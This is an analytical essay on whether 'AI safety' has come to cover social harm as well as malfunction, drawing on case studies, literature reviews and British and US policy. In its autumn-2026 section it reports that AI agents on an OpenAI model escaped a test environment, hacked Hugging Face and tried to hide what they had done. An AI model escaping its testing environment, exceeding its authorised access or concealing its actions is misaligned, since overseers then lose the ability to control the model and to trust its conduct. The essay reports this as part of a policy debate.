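The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has no safety principle, so a fatal crash has to be considered under one of its other principles. Competence fits this crash fairly well, because it requires operators to know when to overrule a system, and Uber's operator was not watching the road. Under the AI Act, emergency braking is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people, even though nothing had broken in this case. But the Act leaves most requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle legislation.

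As with the hiring tool, an engineer using Guide 51 could count any illness or suicide in the Dutch case as harm, but not the unequal treatment. However, few engineers assessing a scoring program would have traced its effects from the model flagging a family, to an official demanding the money back, to the family falling into debt, to somebody becoming ill.

Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition gives its strangest result in the Character.AI case. It counts only unintended harm as an accident. The judge found the mother's complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew about the risks, which helped persuade her that the company could owe users a duty of care. Evidence of that knowledge would strengthen the lawsuit but make it harder to call the death an accident, and therefore a safety problem in the paper's sense. Knowing about a risk is not quite the same as expecting a death,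 though, so the definition could be read either way.

Companion chatbots are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or another vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A design that made a 14-year-old emotionally dependent might fall under this ban, but a court would have to decide whether it "exploited" his age. If the ban did not apply, the company's main duty under the Act would be to make clear to users that they were talking to a machine.

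Guide 51 covers more of the Myanmar case than its reputation might suggest. The deaths and burnt homes count as harm, and the guide covers foreseeable misuse. Someone could object that ISO/IEC had careless customers in mind rather than an army, but this objection is weaker when a company has been receiving warnings about the misuse for some time. Hatred that nobody acted on would not be harm under the guide.

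Amodei and colleagues' definition divides these events into two kinds. The propaganda was deliberate, and they treat abuse as a separate problem. But an algorithm that is optimized for reactions and spreads hatred as a side effect resembles their example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The AI Act does not list ranking social media posts as a high-risk use, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public security and civic debate.

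The "Safety" entry for the small Wikipedias is perhaps the most surprising in the table. Amodei and colleagues list no kinds of harm, so their definition does not exclude damage to a language. A model that has seen little Greenlandic but produces fluent-looking nonsense also resembles their example of a robot that moves from an office to a factory. It is unclear whether they would have called the result harmful, because all their examples are about objects, people and machines.

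### Kind, cause, label and object

In the last row, UNESCO and ISO/IEC disagree about what kind of effect counts as harm. UNESCO has a policy on the decline of languages, whereas ISO/IEC does not count such a decline as harm. Better evidence about Greenlandic would not resolve this, because they do not disagree about the facts.

For Amodei and colleagues, the classification depends mostly on the cause, as it did with the hiring tool. They would put the Dutch case under fairness because officials chose nationality as an indicator. If the model had instead learned the same bias from old case files, they would have classed the result as an accident. Both may have happened, since the model was self-learning.

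Most of the disagreement in the Dutch row is only about labels. The IEEE's volunteers, the expert group, UNESCO and the EU's lawmakers all treat this kind of discrimination as wrong, but they put it under headings other than safety. ISO/IEC are the exception, because Guide 51 has no heading other than safety under which it could go.

The AI Act's two "not covered" entries result instead from which uses the law regulates. EU lawmakers do count some harm to society, but their list of high-risk uses includes neither ranking posts nor translating encyclopedias.

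Two of the five cases are examples of the less familiar combinations on the first section's grid. In Tempe, the car killed someone largely because it worked as designed, and on the small Wikipedias, translation programs may be damaging a culture by getting words wrong. Five hand-picked cases cannot show how common either combination is.

### What another label changes

How a case is labeled usually affects who examines it and what questions they ask. In Tempe, accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash and looked for missing layers of protection. The NTSB recommends changes but does not assign blame. Uber made several changes, including keeping Volvo's own emergency braking available while Uber's software drove.

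The Dutch data protection authority had to decide whether the tax authority was legally allowed to process nationality at all. Once it decided that the tax authority was not, it did not have to estimate how much nationality had raised anyone's score or how much discrimination people might tolerate. This legal test is much simpler than a risk assessment, and it leaves an organisation less room to argue.

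It also leaves out what happens to a family that the model flags by mistake. A safety engineer would have asked about this and might have discovered that the family faced financial ruin, which would have been a serious problem even if the model had flagged families at random. But the same engineer might have kept nationality as an indicator if it made the scores more accurate, a problem that a check for discrimination would probably have caught.

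The legal route was slow. The tax authority should have deleted the data on second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority says it stopped using them in the model in October 2018. The regulator published its findings in July 2020. It fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. A data protection expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons questioned how much a fine on a government body means when taxpayers provide the money.

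A safety label, too, stops a release only if somebody has the power to act on it. Everyone would have agreed that a self-driving car can be dangerous, yet no federal agency had to approve Uber's tests before they began. The NTSB called for such a review only after the fatal crash, as ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) describes. A rights label can also hold up a release if the law requires it. The AI Act lists decisions on public benefits as high-risk. The provider of a model like the Dutch one will therefore have to deal with risks to fundamental rights before putting it on the market, and a public body will have to assess its effects on those rights before first using it.

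The important label in the Character.AI case was "product". The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech. She ruled that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. The mother could therefore use product liability to challenge the missing age check, but not what a character said about suicide. Because of the settlement, no higher court will review this distinction in her case.

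Engineers who treated such a death as a safety matter could have analysed it with their ordinary tools. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) sketches a "bow-tie" diagram for a chatbot that produces abusive or dangerous text. The diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences, including psychological harm, on the right. Engineers then look for barriers on each side, such as adversarial testing before the event and limits on use after it. For Character.AI, the event might be a character encouraging a suicidal child, and an age check would be an obvious barrier on the left. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company added pop-ups about mental health services and blocked under-18s from open-ended chats only after families had sued.

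The complaint also says that Google engineers, including the two who later founded Character.AI, developed a chatbot model called LaMDA. The two wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. If this account is right, it hardly mattered which policy covered the risk, because Google was willing to enforce both. The two then left and launched their own chatbot at Character.AI, where those policies did not apply.

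A bow-tie diagram for Myanmar would be much harder to draw, because the causes include decades of ethnic conflict and the army's decisions. Facebook instead commissioned a human rights assessment from a consultancy, which published its recommendations more than a year after the killings began. The consultants had no power to make the company change how it ranked posts.

The assessors for the small Wikipedias were volunteers who happened to know the language or had learned enough of it to see that the articles were nonsense. Wehr could delete articles, and Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the Greenlandic edition, but neither had any say over the translation programs.

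## Whether the meaning of AI safety has shifted

People who say that AI safety has moved from preventing errors to preventing social harm may mean that social harm has replaced functional error as the main concern, or that it has become a concern alongside functional error. They may also mean that two groups used the term differently all along and one of them has become more prominent.

Supporting the replacement claim would require texts by the same authors or organisations from different years, in which the later ones cover errors less. The addition claim would require a similar series in which errors remain and social harm begins to appear under the word "safety". The claim about two communities would require that the groups define safety differently at any one date, that each group's definition stay fairly constant over time, and that few people belong to both groups.

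If a collection of texts from different years doesn't record who wrote them, readers can mistake a change in the mix of authors for a change in what "safety" means. Suppose that in 2016 engineers publish 80 papers that use "safety" to mean protection from malfunctions, and social scientists publish 20 that use it to mean protection from discrimination. In 2024 the engineers publish 100 and the social scientists 300. The share of papers using the second meaning has risen from 20% to 75%, though no author has changed what they mean by the word.

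The replacement claim also rests on the doubtful premise that safety first meant preventing errors. Engineers never limited safety to that, as the guards on early machinery show, and AI researchers did not start with errors either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces early concern about the safety of AI to discussions of hypothetical superintelligence in the mid-2000s. Amodei and colleagues' agenda on accidents came about a decade later.

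### Ethics guidelines up to 2019

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, most often written by companies and government agencies. Sixty of the documents include non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm. Harm in these mainly means discrimination (seven documents cited), violation of privacy (seven) or bodily harm (eight). The paper cites far fewer documents for other social harms, with the same single document cited for loss of skills and for damage to long-term social well-being.

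Discrimination was therefore an established part of harm prevention in ethics guidelines by 2019, so a later shift can't have introduced it. The study can't show when guidelines began to include it. The study is a snapshot, and 88% of the documents came out after 2016, which leaves few older ones for comparison.

The review by Jobin and colleagues also can't show how many of the documents treat discrimination as a safety problem. It puts "safety", "security", "harm" and "prevention" under non-maleficence, so calls for safe systems are counted together with calls to avoid harm. Non-discrimination also appears under justice and fairness, a principle in 68 of the documents. Issuers in the United States and Britain account for about 40% of the sample, while no African or South American country has a document of its own in it.

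### What safety researchers write about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research papers instead of guidelines. They searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, then read the results and kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed.

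They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as when a program misclassifies images because some of its training examples were mislabelled. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour and includes the few papers that discuss human extinction directly. This result would be very surprising if social harm had replaced functional error in this literature by 2023.

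But the search terms partly determined this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" but not for "fair" or "bias", so they were more likely to find papers on robustness than on fairness. Discrimination is not one of their eight types either. They put papers on violations of privacy or ethical principles under headings such as "lack of monitoring", so a rise in papers on social harm could be hard to spot in their yearly counts. The counts do show that research on AI safety in general has grown since 2016.

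Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued that recent public discussion had narrowed AI safety to extinction and similar risks, and that this could put off researchers who work on ordinary failures.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), comes closer to measuring change. They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, which both began in 2018. They used software to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how similar the lists were. Over the years, safety papers became more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way.

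This is the best evidence from research papers for the addition claim, but papers can have similar content without sharing a concept of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. The scores would also rise if safety researchers stopped writing about robot controllers and started writing about chatbots, which ethics researchers were writing about too, even if neither group had changed what it meant by "safety".

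Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified the papers by hand and found that safety researchers still had little to offer on understanding or reducing bias. Involving affected people, a common practice in ethics research, was also almost entirely absent from safety researchers' work. Ethics research had moved somewhat toward safety, with papers starting to cover attacks that trick chatbots into ignoring their restrictions.

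The study left out work presented as "sociotechnical AI safety" on the grounds that it was unclear what the term meant in practice. That was a reasonable way to keep the two samples apart, but authors who use the term are probably among the most likely to treat social harm as a safety problem. The study may therefore have missed some of the work that adds social harm to the meaning of AI safety.

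### One company's vocabulary

Studying a single organisation at least partly avoids the problem of a changing mix of authors. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The table gives the counts for some of those years.

| Word | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
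|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI wrote far more about safety after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it still rarely used the word "ethics". Only 16 of the articles use any form of the word, usually in passing. In 2024, for instance, the company mentioned ethics when it announced a new chief compliance officer, because the word was in his previous job title. It had also tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven use the word "ethics" in the text.

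These are raw counts, so they rise when the company publishes more or longer articles. They also combine different senses of a word. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, probably because in one branch of machine learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The meaning of "safety" could likewise have expanded to include discrimination without changing the word's count. Wilfley and colleagues show that OpenAI did not adopt the vocabulary of ethics researchers, which is some evidence against replacement. Finding out whether OpenAI added social harm to its idea of safety would require reading the passages and classifying them by topic.

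### Separate communities

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that has been growing since the early 2000s. Its members share an interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. They also share an interest in the related ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. They meet through web forums and career advice, forecast how AI will develop, publish research and run prize competitions.

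This community became much more influential in 2022, partly because a fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it large grants. FTX went bankrupt the same year, but the community's ideas had already reached newspapers and governments. This supports the claim that one group became more widely heard. However, that group worried mostly about catastrophe, so its rise would have moved the public meaning of safety away from social harm.

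Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and mention AI ethics researchers mainly for contrast. Their study can show that people in the safety community have their own shared ideas and institutions, but not how often anyone else used the word "safety" or what they meant by it.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

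They then examined co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. The separate figures for each field were lower, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, presumably because of how the overall figure counts people who work on both. A chain of co-authors connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher within five steps in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

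The gap between the two fields is real, but Roytburg and Miller make it sound deeper than it appears in their data. About half of the authors they studied had written papers that matched keywords from both lists. They also stress that the fields depend on a few people to connect them, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the way researchers collaborate in general.

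Their study provides little evidence about whether the meaning of "safety" has changed, because they combined six years of papers into one network. It also provides little evidence about what researchers mean by the word, because keyword lists determined which papers were classed as safety research. A paper on biased chatbots could be classed as ethics even if its authors considered bias a safety problem.

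Safety engineers make up a third group, which neither study covers separately. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that definitions of safety in discussions of AI seldom overlap with the one used in safety-critical fields, and may even contradict it. It warns that AI developers want to replace traditional safety assessments with broad tests of what a model can do, including for military systems. Around the same time, some engineers were considering a wider definition. In the newsletter article *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) discuss whether engineers can realistically extend safety to the moral, social and economic harm that AI causes. They present this as an open question, which suggests that most of their colleagues had not yet done it.

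### What governments meant in 2022 and 2023

Governments took up the word later than researchers did, and they have used it less consistently. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American texts that cover such different harms that a system could be safe under either one and unsafe under the other. The first principle of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is "Safe and Effective Systems", which Wang reads as covering discrimination and bias. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature considered in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses.

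The contrast is somewhat weaker than Wang suggests, because the blueprint has a separate principle on discrimination by algorithms. But Wang usefully explains why officials tolerate such differences. He calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups work together without agreeing on exactly what it is. In October 2023, the White House could put civil rights, jobs and biological weapons into one executive order on safe AI, and each group could find its own concern there.

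The British government used the same flexibility when it organised the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Beforehand, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, had pointed out that "AI safety" was not an established term and urged the government to define it broadly. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, defined it broadly as the "prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". This covered deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, economic or of other kinds, to anyone from individuals to the whole world.

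The summit's agenda was much narrower than the definition. According to the AI Safety Institute, an earlier government discussion paper had set out misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems as the three main areas of risk. But the UK government wanted the summit to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. It thought misinformation, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation were better dealt with through existing international work, such as that at the OECD and the Council of Europe. In the chair's statement afterwards, the UK government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, although they had also discussed wider effects on society.

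Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to this emphasis at the summit. In remarks that Wang quotes, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake sexual images, and asked whether that was not "existential for her". Harris wanted "safety" to cover this kind of harm too, without denying that extinction would be a safety problem.

In the same week, the British government set up an AI Safety Institute with a wider remit than the summit's. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) goes into more detail and lists four groups of "safety-relevant properties" for the institute to test:

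- capabilities that could help people misuse AI
- capabilities that could worsen harm to society, including psychological effects, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control.

This is the clearest case of addition in the government texts, because it explicitly includes discrimination in safety and keeps the other concerns. Even so, the institute would probably not have examined the hiring tool, since the institute was to focus on the most advanced AI and had no power to regulate. It also did not intend to declare any system "safe".

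### Two institutes and a framework in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to commit cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that its work would not change.

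Both statements can be true only if the institute (AISI) had been doing little on bias. It had done some work on society, since it listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests before the change. Some of that work seems to have survived under the new name. AISI's examples of its research areas do not include bias, but they do include how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads.

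The renaming may be indirect evidence that people had come to include social harm in "safety". If everyone had taken the word to mean malfunctions and catastrophes, ministers would have had less reason to explain that the institute would not deal with bias. But ministers may have been addressing the new US administration, which was hostile to work on bias and had taken office a few weeks earlier.

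In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security". The new centre would deal with demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would assess foreign AI systems.

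In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. NIST was still working on the revision in 2026. The agency could comply fully without changing its narrow definition of safety, since the instruction is more likely to affect the framework's much broader concept of harm.

Ministers in both countries narrowed what their institutes work on. Neither government published a new definition of safety or argued that discrimination is harmless.

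### The debate in autumn 2026

In Britain, the broad definition remained in use after the institute changed its name. Rough's October 2026 briefing for the House of Commons Library still uses it. The first risk she describes is biased training data, and her example is a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic groups. She distinguishes two kinds of current approaches to AI safety. Technical approaches aim for systems that are reliable, secure and do as instructed, while sociotechnical approaches also examine the society, politics and culture around a system.

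British law has added another use of the word. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. The government had not used this power by October.

Much of the public debate that autumn was about loss of control. During a test in the summer, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, got onto the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The agents went beyond what their operators intended, so the incident was an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense. In September, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Rough also reports that governments and major AI developers were discussing whether to slow AI development.

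Critics complain that such debates draw attention away from harm that people are already suffering, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Because money, talent and attention are limited, these critics say, devoting them to unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whose rights AI is violating now, many of whom belong to marginalised groups. They object that this delays justice for these people until a danger that may never arise has been dealt with. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise described the two fields as competing for funding and public attention.

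The complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from bias has some force, because a small institute can't test for everything and a minister who spends a week on runaway agents has less time for hiring software. But it doesn't fit the decisions of 2025 well. When the British government took bias off its institute's agenda, it cited weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the American government objected to what it saw as censorship. Neither gave extinction as the reason. Politics and national security explain these decisions better than worries about superintelligence do.

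The summer's incident also weakens versions of the complaint that treat loss of control as pure speculation, although a break-in at one company is far less severe than human extinction.

The complaint is mostly about priorities. Someone can accept that discrimination is a safety problem and still think preventing extinction should come first, while someone else can consider discrimination a rights violation rather than a safety problem and still want the government to address it first.

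### The claim that fits best

The evidence gives least support to the view that social harm has replaced malfunctions as the concern of AI safety. Nobody has produced a series of texts in which an organisation makes that switch, and the incident at Hugging Face made unintended behaviour a bigger public concern than it had been for years.

Some documents did add social concerns to the meaning of AI safety, including the British institute's founding paper and UL's 2026 document on AI products, which includes bias among its topics. But such additions depend on whoever is in charge, and the British government partly reversed its own within fifteen months. The more stable bodies have mostly put new social concerns beside safety rather than within it, as the European expert group did between its draft and its final text in 2019.

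The claim that different communities mean different things by AI safety explains more of the evidence, provided it includes at least three communities: safety engineers, researchers worried about catastrophe, and researchers in AI ethics. These groups had different concerns before governments took an interest, and most of their members still work with people from their own group. The biggest change after 2022 was in which groups governments listened to, and governments' attention has not moved steadily towards social harm.

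I am only moderately confident that the communities' meanings of AI safety have stayed much the same, because the ideal study doesn't exist yet. It would collect everything a few dozen organisations wrote about AI safety from about 2015 onwards and record which harms each passage includes under the term. If the same organisations steadily included more social harm, that would be good evidence that they had added to the term's meaning.

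## Whether social harm belongs inside safety

Some academics argue that groups with different definitions of "AI safety" shouldn't simply keep them, but disagree about what should change. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to human extinction. Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York want safety engineers to add only psychological harm to the physical harm they already deal with. The hiring tool is a safety problem under the first proposal, but usually not under the second.

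### A field for every kind of harm

*What Is AI Safety?* defines AI safety research as any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition but don't follow it in practice, because they often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal topics.

The two philosophers ask which concept of AI safety would be best, whatever people mean by the term now. They say the concept should explain what unites the research that people already call AI safety, and that adopting it should help reduce harm from AI. They argue that their definition meets both criteria better than two narrower ones, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

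On unity, they point out that AI safety already includes both philosophers who study whether intelligent machines would seek power and programmers who teach models to detect unusual inputs. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI. The catastrophic definition fits the programmers' work poorly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such material. The engineering definition fits the philosophers' work poorly, because they don't use engineering methods.

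This is a good argument against the two narrower definitions, but it does less to support the broad one. A shared aim doesn't always make a useful field. Floods, drowning and cholera are all harms from water, but the people who prevent them need different training and would learn little from one another. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions have a common cause and some common remedies, but the hiring tool has much less in common with an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

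Sorting research by its aim can also put identical experiments in different categories. If one engineer studies unusual inputs to protect patients and another runs the same experiment to reduce waste in a biscuit factory, only the first is doing AI safety under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make nearly the same complaint about the catastrophic definition, under which two similar experiments can get different labels because only one author mentions future systems.

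The broad definition is at least usable. Yu and colleagues used it to choose the 210 tests in their review, so they searched for "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" as well as "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review did not search for fairness or bias, and it covered noticeably different research.

### Whether a broader field would prevent more harm

For their second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders rank projects only by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. The other two work the same way, except that one considers only catastrophes and the other only engineering. Ruling out options can't help a funder who already picks the best ones, so the first community should prevent the most harm.

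The conclusion follows almost automatically, because the first community chooses so well. Real funders have to estimate:

expected harm prevented = chance of success × harm prevented if the project succeeds

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first, on biased hiring software, is almost certain to prevent 30 units of harm. The second, on runaway AI, would prevent 100,000 units if it succeeded, but it would probably fail.

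| Chance that the runaway-AI project succeeds | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 units | Runaway AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 units | Hiring software |

Nobody can reliably estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so a funder might fall back on whatever is easiest to measure or most popular with voters. People who worry about extinction have long feared something like this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports their concern that attention to ordinary problems could push existential risk out of legislation. But the article also suggests that worries about jobs and surveillance may get voters and politicians interested in the larger risks.

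Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority under their definition. Funders would still choose it if it prevented more harm than other research, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't. This answers the worry about an ideal funder but not the one about real institutions. However, the little evidence available from such institutions doesn't clearly support the worry. When British ministers narrowed their AI Safety Institute's work in 2025, for example, they dropped bias and kept weapons and cyberattacks.

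The comparison of three communities also leaves out neighbouring fields. If safety researchers dealt only with catastrophe and a well-funded field of AI ethics dealt with bias, the two together might prevent as much harm as one large field covering both. The definition matters more when money and political attention go to work labelled "safety".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that, under the catastrophic definition, a developer could talk about safety in the distant future while resisting rules on the products it sells now. That danger is real, but their own definition has a similar one, because a developer could advertise its progress in making chatbots less rude as "safety" while neglecting the risk that its model could help with cyberattacks.

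### Power, legitimacy and explanations

Even the broad definition leaves out much of AI ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool corrects it so that women do as well as equally qualified men. An applicant may still want to know why she was rejected and how to challenge the decision. If she has a right to an explanation whether or not it prevents any harm, research on providing one falls outside the definition.

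Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude from AI safety the question of who is entitled to power. If a city let an AI system allocate public housing, for example, residents could object that nobody they elected can overrule it, even if it was fairer than the officials had been. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do include research on private concentrations of power when the research aims to prevent harm. They exclude justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and research on using AI to help people flourish.

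Their exclusion of work that questions whether an outcome is harmful or measurable is harder to defend. In their view, such work often belongs elsewhere because safety research mostly takes both points for granted. But safety researchers need this work to decide which harms to prevent. Showing that a popular measure of fairness misses what applicants care about, for example, helps them do that job better.

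In their 2023 *Science* article, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the alternative as studying an AI system's risks within the larger social systems it belongs to. Fearnley and colleagues quote a passage in which Lazar and Nelson warn that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and add that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

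Lazar and Nelson argue that safety should cover more kinds of harm and that researchers should study more of the causes. Someone could accept the second claim without the first. Uber's managers rarely checked whether their operators were watching the road, so even an engineer who cares only about physical injury has a reason to study management and incentives.

Lazar also helped to organise a workshop at Stanford in November 2023. It brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Afterwards, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he called for deep technical work together with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Both matter for the hiring tool. An engineer can remove its bias, but if customers pay the maker only for saving recruiters' time, nobody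 has much reason to check that the bias stays removed.

An official US advisory committee took a similar view, recommending that the US AI Safety Institute treat safety as an "expansive field" that includes broader societal concerns (quoted in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, 2024). But not everyone who worries about social harm likes the label "safety." In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected that Kamala Harris's 2023 speech, despite its broad account of AI risk, still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI.'"

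### Why the York team stops at psychological harm

Safety engineers identify how a system could cause harm, analyse how likely and severe the harm is, and evaluate whether the risk is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues at York argue that all three steps are difficult for systemic harm, meaning widespread harm to communities and social structures.

The voice assistant that drives a minority language out of use illustrates their case well. A tester checking its answers would find nothing wrong. To estimate how likely the language is to disappear, an engineer would have to forecast decades of schooling, migration and television. Even then, the engineer would have no accepted way to decide what chance of losing a language is tolerable.

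Their second argument is that safety would become too broad a subject. They quote John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares AI safety with workplace safety by asking readers to imagine that OSHA, the US agency responsible for it, also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

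The comparison with OSHA is helpful, but OSHA can ignore discrimination because another US agency handles it. If nobody else has the power to check AI systems for discrimination, a narrow safety agency would leave it unchecked. Tasioulas's point about the concept of safety is stronger, because an engineer can't tell what to look for from a word that covers every value.

The York team accepts, though, that considering only physical harm is too narrow, and proposes adding emotional and mental suffering. They count even passing frustration as psychological harm, but a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so a chatbot that occasionally annoys people could still be safe.

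The York team cites the regulation of social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and in 2024 Australia passed a ban on social media for children under 16. These laws show that governments will regulate psychological harm, but not that engineers can estimate it. The precedent also extends further than the team wants, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks of social harm, such as damage to civic debate.

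The proposal gives an odd result for the hiring tool. The women on page two don't know that software ranked them, so most of them aren't distressed by it. If a newspaper revealed the ranking, many of them would be upset, and the tool would count as less safe under the proposal even though it treated women no worse than before. The York team would say that the discrimination was an ethical problem all along, because their definition of ethical AI covers social, political and cultural harm as well as the harms that belong to safety.

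They describe safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, but their argument implies the reverse. If safety is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be ethical, then ethical systems are a subset of safe ones, which also include unethical systems such as the hiring tool.

### Safety and value alignment

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which Heidy Khlaaf wrote in 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, instead separates safety from value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as a kind of system requirement because it expresses what people want a system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to others, whether or not it meets its requirements.

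A self-driving car might be required to take passengers where they want to go and respect their wishes. If a passenger is in a hurry, a car that follows this requirement might drive too close to the car in front. Keeping a safe distance is a safety requirement, which engineers find by studying how the first requirement could hurt someone. Khlaaf complains that developers have neglected this step because they assume a system that does what they intended must be safe.

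Khlaaf's argument counts against defining safety purely by intention, but not against including social harm. She describes safety as protecting life, the environment and assets, but the second-highest of the four levels on her severity scale, "critical", includes discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm and "consequential error to many individuals". A court could probably call a lost interview a consequential error. She also says assessors should always consider sex, race and other protected characteristics.

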